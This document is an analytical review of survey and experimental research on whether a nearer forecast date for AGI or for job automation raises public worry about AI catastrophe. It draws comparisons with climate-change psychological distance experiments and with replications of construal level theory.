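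Earlier surveys give some reason to doubt this explanation. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, published by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), the public's combined forecast already gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2026.

Those forecasts may not have reflected firm beliefs, though, since some people probably answer "about 50%" when they have no idea. The respondents were also forecasting when somebody would build such machines, whereas Menon and Zhang's participants read about machines replacing workers. That would take longer because employers have to buy the machines, regulators have to approve them and patients have to accept them. Someone could expect a laboratory to have human-level AI by 2026 and still find it absurd that most nurses would be out of work by then.

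Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so the experiment cannot settle the question. Chance could also explain why only the 2060 group stood out, as the invented numbers above show, in which case there would be no real difference for credibility to explain.

More people today would probably believe a warning about the next two or three years. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey, very few US adults thought that expert-level AI would never be developed. On jobs, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. In Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 people, only 11% disagreed that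 such losses would happen within ten years.

None of these surveys repeats a question from 2024, so they can't show how much opinion has changed. If people now find near dates more believable, they will also be less surprised by them. Someone who already expects AGI in 2028 learns nothing from reading that it will arrive then. A distant date would now surprise such people more, so researchers might learn more from a new experiment that reassures people with a distant date than from one that alarms them with a near one.

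### Jobs in 10, 20 or 50 years

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey included an earlier experiment on time and jobs. Respondents said whether they agreed that "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate". Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave each person a time frame of the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or no time frame. The four groups were equally likely, according to Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, so each had about 500 people.

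| Time frame | Average agreement (negative means disagreement) |
|---|---|
| None | -0.52 |
| 10 years | -0.67 |
| 20 years | -0.64 |
| 50 years | -0.58 |

People were slightly more pessimistic about the next 10 years than about the next 50, but none of the differences between time frames was statistically significant. Based on the test results in GovAI's appendix, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 10 and 50 years is roughly -0.24 to 0.06. About a quarter of respondents in every group answered "don't know", which makes a small difference harder to detect.

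Zhang and Dafoe found the result puzzling. If machines will gradually take over more human work, people should expect more job losses over 50 years than over 10. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents expected a difficult decade, after which institutions would adapt and the labour market would settle. That would fit the public's belief that high-level machine intelligence was more likely than not within ten years. But respondents may instead have answered from a general feeling about automation and ignored the time frame. Each person saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to compare a short period with a long one.

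This experiment tested whether people adjust their view of AI's effects when researchers change the period in question, and it found no clear sign that they do. If people treat questions about catastrophe the same way, surveys that ask for the risk by 2050 and by 2100 may get similar answers from the public, even though a consistent forecaster would give different ones. The experiment did not test the effect of expecting AI sooner, because nobody read a forecast of when AI would arrive. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 could keep that belief in every group.

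### Why job loss is a poor substitute for catastrophe

In one respect, the date should matter more for jobs than for catastrophe. A 55-year-old teacher could lose her job to AI in 2030 but will have retired long before 2060. An AI that wiped out humanity in 2060 might still kill her, and would kill her children and grandchildren. If a nearer date doesn't make people more worried about their own jobs, it seems less likely to make them more worried about extinction. This argument is weaker because Menon and Zhang's texts didn't clearly change when people expected AI to arrive.

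Other differences suggest that worry about catastrophe could respond more than worry about job loss. Most adults have thought about losing a job, and many know someone who has lost one, so their views may be hard to change. Fewer have thought about losing control of AI. At the Harvard event, people who had heard only a little about the subject before were especially likely to raise their risk estimates, and alarming headlines raised concern about existential risk in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich that respondents were still much more worried about AI's present risks than about possible future catastrophes. Worry about catastrophe therefore has more room to rise.

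People may also respond more strongly to some risks than to others. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs were among the most likely to make people act and messages about extinction were the least likely. Someone who is moved by the threat to their job but not by the threat of extinction could react to the date when thinking about jobs but not when thinking about extinction.

If AI replaces workers later, people have more time to save money, retrain or retire. A later date for AGI might also give researchers time to learn how to control it, but most of the public has no particular reason to know how that research is going. An ordinary reader could therefore see immediately why a later date helps workers, yet never consider whether it makes AGI safer.

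### Newer trials

At least one more recent trial may have changed people's beliefs about the pace of AI. Fossett and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Harvard Business School and Northwestern registered *Anticipating AI* (2026), whose full title refers to "Beliefs About Technological Progress and Learning Decisions". The public registry entry omits the treatments, outcomes and sample size so that participants cannot find out what the researchers are testing. It lists a start date of July 2025 and a planned end date of 30 September 2026.

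The title suggests that Fossett and colleagues wanted to know whether expecting faster AI progress changes what people choose to learn. For example, someone who thinks AI will soon write all software might not pay for a programming course. If the text shown to participants reliably changes when people expect AI to arrive, researchers could reuse it to study fear of catastrophe, even if this trial did not measure that fear.

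Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment that varies which video its 1,500 participants watch, rather than the date they are given for AI's arrival. The video covers how technology can replace workers, how it can make workers more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. Participants then answer questions to check that they understood the video.

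Bottan and Preuss also add the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before questions for a randomly chosen half of the participants. This lets them measure how a reminder of AI affects people's answers, apart from anything in the videos. Menon and Zhang's study lacked this feature, and part of the extra concern in their combined groups could have come from such a reminder.

### An experiment about catastrophe

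None of these trials answers the question about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the right outcome without varying the date, and Menon and Zhang, who did vary it, measured a different outcome. An experiment that did both would first ask a large random sample of adults how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and when they expect AGI, with AGI plainly defined and "never" as an option. These questions would best come a week or two before the main survey, so that people are less likely to repeat their earlier answers just to seem consistent.

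In the main survey, everyone would read the same description of AGI and of the dangers some experts see in it. Only the forecast date would differ, say 2029, 2040 or 2060, and a fourth group would see no date, to measure the effect of the warning by itself. Every version would have to attribute the forecast to equally impressive experts, or readers might respond to the source rather than the date.

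The forecasts should also be real. Experts disagree enough that researchers could quote one who expects AGI around 2029 and another who expects it around 2060. They could also use a single set of forecasts, such as those the Forecasting Research Institute collects from its panel, and tell one group about the chance that AGI comes early and another about the chance that it comes late. But this contrast is mild and might not change people's expectations much.

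After reading the forecast, participants would give their own expected date again, say how believable they found the forecast, and recall the year it gave. Half would answer these questions before the ones about risk and half after, because giving a date first might prompt people to connect it with the danger, and estimating the risk first might let fear affect the date they give.

The survey should ask separately how likely a catastrophe is by a fixed year, how likely one is at any time if AGI arrives, and how worried people are. An earlier arrival date should raise the first estimate even among people who think AGI is no more dangerous than before, so the second question is needed to show whether they consider early AGI more dangerous. Worry could also rise while both estimates stay the same, because the threat now feels close.

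Participants should also say how sure they are of their answers. Even the people who chose to attend the Harvard event rated their confidence in their risk estimates at only 2.72 out of 5 on average. If the least confident people change their answers most, a small average effect could come from a large shift among people who had barely formed a view.

A nearer date may lead people to infer, for example, that AI is already very powerful or will improve explosively after AGI. The Future of Life Institute found that few Americans expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. Researchers could randomly tell half of each group that progress after AGI would probably be slow. If the 2029 text raised risk estimates only among people who were not told this, they probably worried because the date made them expect fast progress after AGI.

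A pilot study should first measure how far the texts move people's expected dates. If it showed a gap of five years between two groups, and each year added 0.02 standard deviations of worry, the main study would have to detect a difference of 0.10. That takes about 1,570 people per group. Researchers could reduce this number by using people's answers from before the experiment to adjust for much of the existing difference in worry between them. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7, about 800 people per group would be enough, or 3,200 in total. If the texts moved dates by only one year, it would make more sense to write better texts than to recruit tens of thousands of people, since doubling the shift in dates cuts the required sample to a quarter.

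Finally, the researchers should question everyone again about a month later. Menon and Zhang surveyed people only once, so they could not track how individuals' views changed. Some participants may accept a date of 2029 while reading the text, then return to their old forecast within weeks. If their worry also falls, that would fit the idea that the date caused it. Worry that lasts after they have returned to their old forecast probably came from something else in the text.

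## What experiments with dated climate threats found

Climate researchers began varying the date of a threat years before Menon and Zhang did so with AI. The climate experiments give little support to the idea that nearer threats worry people more, and the theory usually cited for this idea doesn't predict it. Campaigners have often assumed that people do too little about climate change because it seems far away, and that making it feel closer would spur them to act. If nearness made threats in general more worrying, a nearer date for AGI should raise worry too.

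### What construal level theory predicts

Menon and Zhang's design drew on construal level theory, the idea that people picture distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed the theory from the observation that people directly experience only the here and now and have to imagine everything else. Something can be distant in time, space or likelihood, or it can be socially distant, as a stranger is more distant than a friend.

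It doesn't follow from this that near events are more worrying. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might think about the fate of humanity, while someone who expects it in 2028 might think about her job and her children's school. Either could be frightening. Thinking concretely might even make extinction less believable, because the steps that would lead to it are hard to picture.

In *"Proximising" Climate Change Reconsidered*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) interpreted the theory to mean that distance affects what people base a judgement on, rather than how strongly they react. People who think about nearby effects of climate change should rely more on immediate feelings such as fear, and people who think about remote effects should rely more on general beliefs, such as scepticism about climate science. A nearer threat could then worry frightened people more without worrying the average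 person more. To predict that Menon and Zhang's 2026 text would cause the most worry, one must also assume that concrete pictures of a threat are scarier than abstract ones.

### How much time affects abstraction

Even the basic claim that distance in time makes thinking more abstract has proved weaker than early studies suggested. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood tested it in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* on 520 students at the University of California, Davis, after registering their analysis plan in advance. The students spent a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year later, then chose between two descriptions of each of 25 everyday actions. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) and "securing the house" (abstract).

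Sánchez and colleagues analysed 485 students after excluding those who, for example, had entered the wrong date. The one-year group chose 13.88 abstract descriptions on average and the one-day group chose 12.60, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.46). A 2015 meta-analysis of earlier studies had put the effect at 0.49. It had also found that distance of any kind had a much smaller effect in online studies (0.15) than in laboratories (0.51), so the effect may be small in online surveys that give people dates for AGI.

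A far larger test found an even smaller effect. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) coordinated 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, they repeated a 1998 experiment in which 32 people imagined doing everyday actions either tomorrow or next year. The effect was 0.92 standard deviations in the original and 0.08 among 2,941 new participants (interval 0.003 to 0.16). An effect of 0.08 means that people imagining next year gave, on average, about a third of one extra abstract answer out of 19. The abstract descriptions also tended to sound nicer, and adjusting for that raised the estimate to 0.12.

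The two results are compatible, since a true effect of about 0.10 to 0.16 would fall within both intervals. But *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply to Calderon and colleagues, argues that their study included many inattentive participants and described distance weakly or confusingly, and it reports a new experiment that did find an effect of time. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the small result, because the estimate stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues excluded the 21.5% of participants who could not say when the actions were supposed to happen. The theory has also done badly in other tests. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, with a total of 6,513 participants, and 19 failed to replicate.

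Small effects on abstraction would produce even smaller effects on worry. Suppose concrete thinking makes people worry more, with a correlation of 0.3. If a nearer date changed how concretely people think by 0.28 standard deviations, it would change worry by about 0.08 (0.28 × 0.3), and an experiment would need about 2,200 people per group to detect this reliably. If the date changed concreteness by only 0.08, as Calderon and colleagues estimated, the experiment would need about 27,000 per group. Menon and Zhang had roughly 610. So if expecting AGI sooner has a large effect on worry, the cause is more likely to be something people infer from the date, such as having less time to prepare, than a change in how concretely they think.

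### Climate change in 2020, 2047 or 2066

The climate experiment most like Menon and Zhang's used "departure dates", the years after which a place's climate will be unlike anything in its recorded past. Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016), in *Here and now, there and then*, gave people in New York State and Singapore mock news articles about what would happen when either New York City or Singapore reached its departure date. The date was 2020, 2047 or 2066, chosen at random. Participants then said how much they supported climate policies, how risky they thought climate change was, and how they felt about it.

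Responses depended on people's politics and where they lived. Some of the largest effects were on support for climate policies among US conservatives, while US liberals and people in Singapore responded less. According to the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*, conservatives supported climate policies most after reading about New York City in 2066. That article described the nearest place but the most distant date, so the result fits the idea that threats in nearer places cause more concern but contradicts the idea that sooner threats do.

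Rickard suggested that 2020, only a few years away at the time, might make people feel despair and helplessness. Her co-author Janet Yang said in University at Buffalo's *Changing the message could help communicate dangers of climate change* (2016) that some dates might be too close and too frightening. Conservatives who doubted climate change may also have found 2020 hard to believe, much as Menon and Zhang suggest some of their readers did with 2026. Or they may have reasoned that policies take decades to work and are worth supporting only if there is time. In that case, the 2020 article could have frightened them most even though the 2066 article increased their support for policies more.

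The result for conservatives is also fairly weak evidence. There were six combinations of city and date, and one had to come out highest even if none made a difference. Yang said the study needed replication. A later experiment with 700 Republicans, *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences*, found that the timing of natural disasters generally had no significant effect on attitudes to climate change. Republicans became more favourable to climate action when the disasters were more severe or affected people like themselves.

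People in Singapore saw more risk in climate change overall and felt worse about it than the Americans did. Yang attributes this to Singapore's tropical climate and limited resources, which make the threat more tangible. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that feeling closer to the threat caused the concern.

### Experiments that made climate change feel closer

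*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), a review of the wider research, reached a similar conclusion about nearness. It found that most people already think climate change is happening now and close by, so a message that it is near would not be new to them. The review drew on 27 opinion polls from around the world, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). In the United States, almost half of respondents already believed in 1997 that climate change had begun.

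People who see climate change as distant don't consistently do less about it either. The British Psychological Society's summary of the review describes people who expected serious consequences for society but few for themselves, and still strongly supported climate policies, particularly when they thought developing countries would suffer. Van Valkengoed and colleagues also reviewed 30 studies of attempts to make climate change feel closer and found very little evidence that this increased action.

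Some of these attempts may have failed because they didn't make climate change feel closer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* that messages about the near future and familiar people had inconsistent effects on how distant climate change felt. Menon and Zhang's experiment had the same problem, since its dates barely changed how soon people expected automation to eliminate jobs.

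Action is also a poor measure of worry. People may be frightened but do nothing because the available policies seem useless, or support those policies without being worried because they also reduce air pollution. The review is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that nearness makes people act than against the idea that it makes them worry.

### Measured fear and induced fear

Brügger and colleagues measured worry and willingness to act in an experiment with 330 UK residents. Participants read about the effects of climate change either in the UK or worldwide, so the texts varied where the effects happened but not when. Those who read about the UK rated the risks to themselves and their area slightly higher (3.49 on average, compared with 3.31), but were no more willing to support climate policies or change their own behaviour. The small rise in perceived risk may reflect information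 as much as nearness, because UK residents learn more about what could happen where they live from a text about the UK.

Each participant also watched one of two videos about climate change. One had dramatic music and showed a car swept away by a flood and dead cattle on dry land. The other covered the same consequences with neutral music and milder pictures. The dramatic video raised average fear from 2.01 to 2.55, but risk ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at 3.41 and 3.39.

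People who reported more fear also perceived more risk, although the video that increased fear did not detectably increase perceived risk. After accounting for age and gender, each additional standard deviation of fear was associated with 0.37 standard deviations more perceived risk among people who had read about the UK, and 0.14 more among those who had read about the world.

Brügger and colleagues suggest that seeing more risk may make people afraid, rather than fear making them see more risk, or that something else, such as attachment to the place where they live, may affect both. Reverse causation or a common cause could also explain a correlation between expecting AGI sooner and worrying more.

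However, the experiment was too small to show that fear has no effect on perceived risk. The dramatic video raised fear by a little over half a standard deviation. If the whole correlation came from fear increasing perceived risk, that much extra fear should have raised the average risk rating by only about 0.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from roughly -0.14 to 0.18, so it doesn't rule out a rise of 0.1. With about 165 people per group, the experiment had around a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise that small.

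### How far the climate results apply to AGI

The climate experiments give good reason not to assume that a nearer date for AGI will make people more worried. They are much weaker evidence that it won't, because AGI differs from climate change in ways that could make its date matter more.

Many people believe they can already see climate change in heatwaves and floods, so they learn little from a new date about whether the threat is real. Expectations about AGI are much less settled, and a convincing forecast could change them a great deal. But an AGI forecast is hard to make convincing because researchers have to choose between experts who disagree by decades, whereas climate researchers could take their departure dates from a published scientific study.

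Climate harm also builds up gradually. A city may see no dramatic change in the year it passes its departure date, and the damage keeps growing afterwards. An AI catastrophe could happen within a few years of AGI, so a 60-year-old who expects one may live to see it if AGI arrives in 2030 but not if it arrives in 2060. She could therefore worry more about an early date than any of the climate experiments would suggest.

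An earlier forecast for AGI can worry readers only if they already believe AGI is dangerous. An article about a city's climate departure date describes the harm itself, whereas an AGI forecast gives only the date a technology is expected to arrive. Moving that date from 2060 to 2030 may not increase worry in someone who has never connected AGI with extinction.

For many others, an early arrival of AGI would be good news. Hardly anyone looks forward to an unfamiliar climate, but people may want AGI for the diseases it could cure or the work it could do. An early date might please the optimists in Fors Connolly and colleagues' Swedish survey and alarm the ambivalents, so average worry could stay the same even if the date mattered to almost everyone. To detect this, an experiment would need to ask people beforehand whether they expect AGI to be good or bad, and afterwards measure hope as well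 as worry.
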